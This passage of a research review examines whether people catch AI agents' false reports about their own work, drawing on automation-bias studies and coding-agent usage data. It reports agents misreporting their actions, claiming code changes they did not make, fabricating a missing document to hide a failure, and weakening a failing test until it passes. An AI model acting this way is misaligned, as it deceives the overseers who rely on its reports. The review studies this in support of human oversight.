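The programmers struggled to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. People who read an AI explanation could apparently tell true answers from false ones almost as well as those who read the article, but they became much less willing to object. The two problems may need different remedies. Programmers who can't see what is wrong with an assertion need better evidence or more skill, while readers who were too easily reassured may only need a reason to be suspicious.

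An AI's explanation of why an answer is right is somewhat like a work report, which also presents the AI's case that its work is sound. But the participants in this study were members of the public checking facts about unfamiliar animals, with little at stake. Developers may be harder to reassure about code they have to maintain.

### What users expect to notice

Users suspect that the worst failures are hard to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts and sort them into 23 types. Agents misreporting their own actions, which the paper calls execution misrepresentation, made up 10.3% of the descriptions. In one post, a user later discovered that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

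The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the failure types and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Types rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −.61 across the 23 types). Execution misrepresentation was among the types rated both serious and hard to notice.

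These ratings record people's beliefs about noticing failures, not how often they actually notice them. People who read a scenario already know what the agent did wrong, so they have to imagine not knowing it. They may also rate a failure as more severe because it sounds well hidden, which would produce the same correlation even if their guesses about noticing were wrong.

Asking people about past experience misses the failures they never discovered. People who said they had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than those who hadn't but thought it plausible. But someone whose agent had misled them without their noticing would say it had never happened to them. Memory also limits these reports, since only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one without a prompt.

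Some users in the survey have stopped trusting reports without checking them. One participant said they always review code changes before committing them, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Participants who considered failures involving misrepresentation often proposed checking the agent's output by hand. Their answers don't show how consistently they do this or how well it works.

### Misreports caught in real work

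Records of real coding sessions contain many misreports that users caught, but they can't show what share of misreports users catch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions but counted a problem only if the developer visibly objected to the agent's behaviour. They excluded cases where the developer silently rejected or corrected the work and cases where nobody noticed anything wrong, so the number of missed misreports is unknown.

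The cases do show how people come to notice misreports, and in two of them the user did not need to read the action log. In one from Yang and colleagues, an agent repaired a program's database set-up and reported that the required tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent then found that its new routine was discarding every command meant to create the tables. In the to-do list case described earlier, the report gave both the old and the new total, and the user asked how the number had gone "from 6 pending to 14".

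Reviewers' decisions may be a better measure. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests written by AI agents and used an automatic score to flag 406 whose descriptions poorly matched the code. When they classified mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common problem was claiming changes that the code did not contain. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others.

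The study doesn't measure how often reviewers notice a false description. Of the 406 flagged requests, 234 came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the rest. Maintainers may also have rejected a request because it was empty, unfinished or badly written, without comparing the description with the code. The study was observational, and about a quarter of the requests that its automatic score flagged in a validation sample were not clearly mismatched. The results still suggest that badly described work is accepted less often.

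### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have planted false work reports and measured how many of them people catch, at least among the computer-science preprints where most of this research appears. The materials for such an experiment already exist, because Yang and colleagues labelled the claims in 435 real reports as faithful or unfaithful, but they used the labels to test detection software, not people.

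How well the existing experiments can substitute for the missing one depends on what a report claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 32% of the claims in agents' reports concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". People can discover that such a claim is false by finding the fault in the work, so the experiments on silent faults give some idea of how often they would. If an agent wrongly reports that its refund calculation is complete, a user who tests a refund will find both the fault and the misreport.

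Another 63% of the claims concerned actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The work itself may not show that such a claim is false, since code can be correct even if the agent never ran the tests it listed. These misreports might be easier to catch than a subtle bug, because a user who opens the log may only have to count the files, or harder, because nothing prompts the user to open it. The only such case observed directly in these studies is the participant who believed that there were three items in the cart.

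## What did earlier research find about people monitoring reliable machines?

Psychologists were measuring how well people supervise machines decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. In their experiments, people helped by a reliable machine often missed events they would have caught unaided, particularly when they had other work to do. The machines were mostly simulated cockpit aids and alarms, and none wrote reports about its own work. The experiments are therefore good evidence about human attention but only indirect evidence about how well people detect misreports.

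### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person watched for trouble. Designers often automated a job because they considered the operator unreliable, then left the operator the tasks they could not automate, including noticing when the computer went wrong.

Bainbridge, citing earlier studies of vigilance, argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a written record doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

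The operator may also be unable to judge the computer's work. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only decide whether the results seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". This applies to some misreports more than others, since even a user who is worse than an agent at reviewing code can count the files in the agent's action log.

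Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In experiments by Guo and colleagues, some agents invented a missing document and saved it under the requested name, which hid the failure.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier research and industrial experience and includes no new experiment. It also predicts that operators' skills will fade without use, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training.

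### Steady machines and busy people

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether a machine's record affects how well people monitor it. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

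After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. Some of those in the constant condition had a routine that performed poorly throughout, so good performance alone doesn't explain the result. People may also pay less attention to a machine when it is predictable.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. This may explain why an earlier experiment with a simulated air-traffic monitoring task did not find the expected drop in alertness and detection when people had a computer aid. The result also suggests that competition for attention mattered more than boredom, at least in sessions this short.

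Real autopilots fail much less often than most laboratory machines, which must fail often enough for researchers to measure detection. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) examined more realistic reliability in two studies. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance declined further as people gained experience with the system. People also did worse when the display was more demanding to monitor.

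The decline with experience is the older finding most relevant to whether growing reliance weakens detection, although three laboratory sessions are very different from months of use at work. A single failure also provides little information about any one participant, because it shows only whether they caught it, and researchers can't tell from it whether a participant judged poorly or was reluctant to object.

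*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often monitored worse overall. Trust may not have caused the worse monitoring, because greater reliability both raised trust and worsened monitoring.

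### Missed events and false instructions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of other available evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contradicting evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the results, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave them instructions.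 The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

Each participant faced 100 events. In the group with the aid, the aid gave no instruction on six events and a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
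| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid still improved people's overall scores, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. The 3% figure understates how often unaided people made mistakes. The researchers counted an event as missed only if the person didn't respond at all, so a wrong button press counted as noticing. On the other 88 events, where only correct responses counted, unaided participants succeeded 82% of the time.

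The aid announced 94% of events, but participants estimated afterwards that it had announced only about 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Their reliance on the aid therefore didn't come from thinking it was infallible. People can evidently rely on an aid too much even when they think it is worse than it is.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. In a later questionnaire, the pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

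Among the older findings, commission errors are the closest to accepting a misreport, because most people acted on the aid's claim even though a reliable record contradicted it. Omission errors resemble the case in which an agent leaves a problem out of its report and the user never looks for it. But the aid gave instructions about the aircraft, whereas a work report describes what the agent itself did, and people may be more or less sceptical of such a description.

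### How attention drifts away and comes back

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. In their account, a person's general attitude to automation and their experience of the particular machine make them more or less inclined to leave it unchecked. The situation also matters, because someone with several jobs has more reason to look elsewhere than someone with only one.

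Attention then moves from the machine's raw readings to the other work. The person may stop looking at the readings, or look without taking them in. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the person learns that checking was unnecessary and becomes less inclined to do it over time. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness".

A failure reverses the process if the person notices it. Their trust falls, they pay more attention to the readings, and then trust slowly recovers as the machine works properly again. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fits this pattern, with a brief improvement after a visible failure. An unnoticed failure has no such effect because it looks like another success.

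Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A 2005 simulation by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman supports the point about experts. Experienced air-traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they had worked without it.

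The conclusion about training may be too pessimistic for people monitoring AI agents. Participants in the coding experiment improved markedly after the researchers showed them which faults they had missed, feedback that simple practice does not provide.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Machines differ in how much of a job they take over. One might only highlight an unusual reading, another might diagnose the fault, and a third might choose the remedy and apply it. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues compared how people performed as machines took over more of the job. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

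The meta-analysis found that people's performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when machines went from analysing information to selecting actions. Coding agents go further, since they also carry out the actions and then describe them. But the meta-analysis's measure of performance included recovering from a failure as well as noticing it, and someone might notice a false report immediately and still struggle to repair the code.

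In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning also reported no such trade-off in a more realistic setting, nuclear control-room simulators staffed by licensed operators. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study hadn't properly tested what happens when automation fails. The dispute leaves it unclear how far results from students doing simplified tasks apply to professionals who know their systems well.

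### Rare targets are easier to miss

The more reliable a machine is, the rarer its failures are, and rarity alone makes things easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had no automated aid, so trust in a machine can't explain the difference. Some of what researchers call complacency may therefore be an ordinary response to rare events.

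Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced the effect mainly to a change in the response criterion. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were no less able to tell targets from other items. They also gave up searching sooner, which resembles accepting an AI's report after a quick glance more than misjudging its contents.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff offered a different explanation in 2007. People who answer "no target" hundreds of times may press that key out of habit and realise their mistake too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let searchers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe's group found that people in a harder search resembling baggage screening still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so habitual key presses explain only part of the effect.

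Some reluctance to report rare problems is reasonable. In the signal detection model introduced earlier, suppose that a missed misreport and a needless objection cost the same. The criterion that keeps the total cost lowest is then

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

where p is the share of reports that are false and ln is the natural logarithm. As false reports become rarer, the best criterion rises. For a user with a sensitivity of 2, it is 0.27 if 37% of reports are false, and the user then catches 77% of them. If only 4% are false, the best criterion is 1.59 and the user catches 28%. Even so, among 1,000 reports, the number of missed misreports falls from about 86 to 29.

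But a missed misreport and a needless objection rarely do equal harm. If the miss does ten times as much, (1 − p) / p must be divided by ten. With 4% of reports false, the best criterion then falls to 0.44, and the user should catch 71% of the false reports. A user who still caught 28% would be far too reluctant to object.

### Objections to "complacency"

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures, the usual evidence for complacency, don't prove it. Someone watching several instruments has to divide their attention, and even if they divide it perfectly, they will be looking elsewhere during some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked the machine less often than its past reliability and the consequences of a failure warranted.

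By that standard, the experiment by Skitka and colleagues doesn't settle the question. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid, so checking them seems to have taken little effort, and people without the aid almost never missed the six critical events. But the experiment didn't measure how often people looked at the gauges or how often they should have.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004, arguing that "complacency" is a folk label that restates the problem instead of explaining it. If the only evidence that someone was complacent is that they missed the failure, complacency can't explain why they missed it. This objection applies less to the attentional account, because researchers can test it separately by recording where people look. With an AI agent, they could record whether the user opened the action log, and for how long.

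### From cockpits to AI agents

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. Monitoring these agents differs from monitoring the machines Bainbridge described in ways that could make misreports easier or harder to catch.

Participants in Skitka's simulation had only 10 seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal, but an agent's action log remains available, and the user can usually read it at their own pace. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people performed well when monitoring was their only task, so a user who sets aside time to check a report may avoid much of the problem. But people often hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. If they read the report while three other agents are waiting for instructions, their situation is closer to that of the participants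 who also had to steer and manage fuel.

An agent's false report is easier to believe than a false reading from a gauge or warning light, because the report can include reasons, file names and test results. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues described earlier, AI explanations made readers much more willing to accept answers. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though the aid gave no explanation and the instruments that contradicted it were in plain view. An agent's user generally has to open the log to find the contradiction.

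A work report gives the reader more to examine than a warning light does. It may contradict itself, as the report on the to-do list did, or contain a claim the user can test in a minute. Nobody has compared the two kinds of failure directly, so it isn't clear whether the extra detail helps readers catch errors more than it reassures them.

Agents also differ from the older machines in how often they fail. The aid in Skitka's study announced 94% of events, and Bailey and Scerbo studied systems that failed even more rarely. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues studied misreported far more often. But users' attention depends on the failures they notice, so an agent whose frequent misreports are seldom caught may seem as dependable to its user as a good autopilot. If users did notice most misreports, the older research would predict that they are fairly alert today and will lapse more often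 as agents improve.

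## Do people check AI work less as they use it more?

Research on older machines suggests that people watch a dependable machine less closely. Studies of modern AI have looked for the same pattern by comparing people using a better AI with people using a worse one, experienced users with new ones, and the same users earlier and later. These comparisons can give different answers. Someone may check less because the AI has improved, even though their own habits haven't changed. Experienced users may differ from beginners because people who dislike checking or errors are quicker to give up on the tool. Only studies that follow the same people over time can show whether a person's checking declines, and their evidence is the weakest of the three.

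The studies in this section measured checking, acceptance of AI answers, or what people said about either. None measured how often people notice when an AI misreports its own work.

### Better AI and less effort

The clearest evidence that a better AI makes people try less comes from recruitment. In "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI, and they knew which they had. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application and were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. They outperformed recruiters with the 85% accurate AI, who worked faster and delegated more.

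The recruiters were assigned their AI at random, so this result is causal. It also shows that people can cut back too far, because the recruiters with the 85% AI lost more from their reduced effort than they gained from its extra ten points of accuracy. A recruiter with the 99% AI would lose much less by simply following it.

However, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI, not the recruiters' experience with it. The result suggests that people will check less when they move to a better agent, perhaps from the first day, but it doesn't show whether people who keep the same agent check it less over time. The recruiters also knew roughly how accurate their AI was, whereas someone using a coding agent usually has to guess how often its reports are false from the few false ones they have caught.

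### What a ready answer does to judgement

Other experiments compare people who can consult an AI with people who can't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition or reasoning. Cognitive surrender is narrower than cognitive offloading, which means handing any mental work to a tool. Someone who multiplies two numbers on a calculator and notices that the answer is far too large has offloaded the calculation without surrendering their judgement.

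*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave. The 1,372 participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied whether the AI's advice was correct. Correct advice improved people's accuracy, and incorrect advice lowered it below that of people with no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

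*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five randomised experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments tested whether people were willing to give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

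In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. One experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, and with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

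The last three experiments added payments for some participants, who earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
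| AI on request | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

The share of correct answers fell, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Payment helped a little. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when nothing was at stake. Part of the problem is therefore unwillingness to think independently, which people can overcome when they have a reason to.

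Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to this AI can't count as sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia might reasonably expect the same here, and the stronger models that the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments show how readily people accept an answer from an AI whose accuracy they don't know, but not whether they would defer as much to one they knew to be unreliable.

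The experiments assigned access to AI at random, so its effect is causal. But each was a single short session, so the results don't show whether the effect grows with use. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked up the AI's answers elsewhere. The option of suspending judgement also applies to an AI's reports about its own work. A user who reads that an agent has reviewed all 221 files can accept the claim, reject it, or hold off until they have looked at the log. If a fluent report makes people less willing to hold off, they will skip the check that would have exposed a misreport.

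### Experienced and new users of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in their own work. By default at the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

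Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The first trend alone would look like declining oversight.

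This is plausible because interrupting an agent can replace refusing its requests for approval. Suppose a user spots one bad action in every 20 turns. While they approve each action by hand, they can refuse the bad one and never need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting, so their interruption rate rises from zero to 5% of turns even though they are just as watchful as before.

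More interruptions don't prove that experienced users watch more closely, because these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which create more occasions to step in. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

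The experienced users in this comparison may also differ from new users in ways that experience didn't cause. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start, and people who were disappointed with it may have stopped using it. Because the data are observational, they can't separate these explanations from a change in individual habits.

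Approvals and interruptions also happen before the agent writes its final report. A user could follow the work closely and then believe a false summary of it, or ignore the work and then test the result thoroughly. To learn whether people detect misreports, researchers would need to know what users do after the agent stops, such as whether they open the log, rerun a test or ask for evidence.

Some reduction in supervision may be justified, because a more capable agent needs less correcting. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people also seem to supervise complicated work less. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.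 Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so users depend more on the report at the end of a long task.

Skilled users hand over more work at a time, too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each request from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not necessarily someone who has used AI for long. People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Expert sessions also succeeded more often, so delegating more doesn't imply supervising badly. We can't use these data to tell whether experts check more, because the language model that rated users' expertise based its ratings partly on what they asked the agent to verify.

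As described earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues found no clear difference in thoroughness between frequent and infrequent users of agents.

### When checking becomes a reflex

People may also check less because they get tired of checking, which researchers call verification fatigue. It can set in within an afternoon. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests.

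Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so such a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To see whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

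Several things could explain this decline. The testers may have been tired, or they may have learned from dozens of harmless requests that reading them was pointless. Rare targets are also easier to miss, as the luggage-search experiments found. Testing the same people on several days could help separate fatigue from habit, since fatigue should wear off by the next morning and a learned habit should carry over. The published results also don't show that session length caused the drop, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. We also can't tell whether testers became worse at recognising danger or only less ready to object, because we don't know how often they refused safe commands early and late in a session.

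There are other reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The experiment also measured whether people notice dangerous commands before the agent runs them, and people may be better or worse at noticing false statements about finished work.

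The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect changed minds or taste rather than errors, but they suggest that people still read some of what the agent sends them. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and require a real decision. Work reports are like plans in both respects, but rejecting a report means reopening a task that seemed finished, whereas a user who rejects a plan loses only a few minutes.

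Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Since August 2026, the automatic check has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so later approval records will be weaker evidence of what users would choose for themselves.

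Double-checking can also use up the hours that AI was supposed to save, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. The article mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they neglected to validate AI-written content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, workers could check AI less without trusting it more. Better tools may not reduce the effort of checking either. *VArify* (2026) presents a system that lets food scientists trace an AI's answer back to its evidence in stages, but leaves open whether the extra evidence makes verification less work or only moves the work elsewhere.

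### Following users over months

Very few studies have followed people as they adopted AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the third, and the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8.

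The study is too small and too loosely controlled to show that checking declined. It had 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people dropped out between waves, and at least 15 of those in the second wave were new. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The differences between waves may therefore come from changes in who answered rather than in people's behavior. The researchers ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group without AI.

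A six-month study describes a "verification bottleneck", in which people are confident that an AI's solution is right but less confident that they could prove it. Participants rated their own ability to prove it, and the study didn't test whether they could find an error in a faulty solution. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest of four maths problems and 47.8% on the hardest, but this difference doesn't show that people became less accurate over the six months.

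If anything, participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest that they did not simply depend on ChatGPT. In the third wave, the most common approach to hard problems was to think first, then search the internet, then consult ChatGPT and process the result further. The share of participants who worked this way had grown from 14.3% to 39.1%. The share who went straight from thinking to ChatGPT peaked at 25.7% in the second wave and then fell to 8.7%. However, searching the internet before asking an AI is different from checking its answer afterwards.

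Some people say they check AI work less over time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). One respondent said they had checked AI results at first, but after using AI for an extended period had "become more trusting of its responses". Others had become less trusting after AI gave them references that didn't exist or claims they knew to be wrong. These accounts show that both changes happen, but not which is more common.

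### Users who keep checking

Most users say they check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% reported checking AI results at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified AI output and 51% said they did so selectively. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% said they compared AI output with external sources.

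Greater familiarity doesn't seem to make people think AI is infallible. After adjusting for use and attitudes, Kelley and colleagues found that people very familiar with generative AI had 2.64 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, and 2.34 times the odds of finding its results trustworthy, compared with people unfamiliar with it. Experienced users may have learned that AI is useful but often wrong.

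Bad experiences with AI may keep people alert. In *Alignment Debt*, 91.5% of users who had encountered unreliable output said they cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of those who hadn't. This fits the older finding that operators pay closer attention again after they notice a failure. But the survey can't show which came first, because people who check more will discover more errors.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI to explore scientific literature. The researchers lost trust in the tools easily, and they developed ways to compensate for the tools' weaknesses and restore their own scholarly judgement. This is evidence against the idea that using AI inevitably makes people passive. But most of the participants were doctoral students who had learned to do research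 before AI tools were widespread, they were working close to their own fields, and explaining every step to an observer may have made them more careful.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied novices who used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Several voiced doubts about its output, but the researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly reacted when something looked wrong. The researchers would have overestimated how much participants checked if they had relied on their stated scepticism.

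Requiring people to review the output may not be enough either. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes using a literature-review tool that required them to approve its work at several points. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking, and those who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more. The survey measured attitudes and didn't record how carefully people reviewed the tool's work.

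Whether people catch misreports depends as much on what prompts them to check as on how often they check. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when the only errors are hard to spot. Gautam and Choi found that AI's confident tone made it harder for researchers to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. Someone who checks only suspicious results would catch inconsistent totals in a report but would have no reason to question a false claim that the AI had read every file, because it looks exactly like a true one.

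## Does heavy reliance weaken the skill needed to spot a false report?

A user who opens the action log still has to choose a check that could expose a false claim, and then understand the result. Heavy use of AI might weaken that ability, because people get less practice at the work they hand over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people learn less about work an AI does for them. Whether experts lose skills they already have is disputed. The studies in this section measured quiz scores, puzzle solving and the detection of growths in the bowel, but not whether people notice false work reports.

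### What it takes to judge "all tests pass"

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop calculates refunds, then reports "All tests pass, so refunds now work." The log shows 60 tests passing and none failing, but if none of those tests issues a refund, they could all pass with the refund code broken. The agent may also have loosened a failing test until it passed. The log would show that edit, but only someone who can read the test would recognise that the edit had weakened it.

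The user therefore won't notice that a proper test of refunds is missing without knowing what one would look like. Some of the experienced developers Dhanorkar studied took passing tests as a guarantee, so this knowledge isn't always enough, but the user can't judge the claim without it.

A programmer who relies on agents may lose this knowledge through disuse, and one who has worked with them from the start may never acquire it. People may also misjudge how well they can check an agent's reports, whether or not their skill has changed.

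### Learning less while using AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI keeps people from learning a skill. In the study, 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

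The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (the paper gives the gap as 17%) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and diagnose errors in code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also the part of the quiz closest to checking an agent's work. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group would have remembered a month later.

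Scores also varied with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
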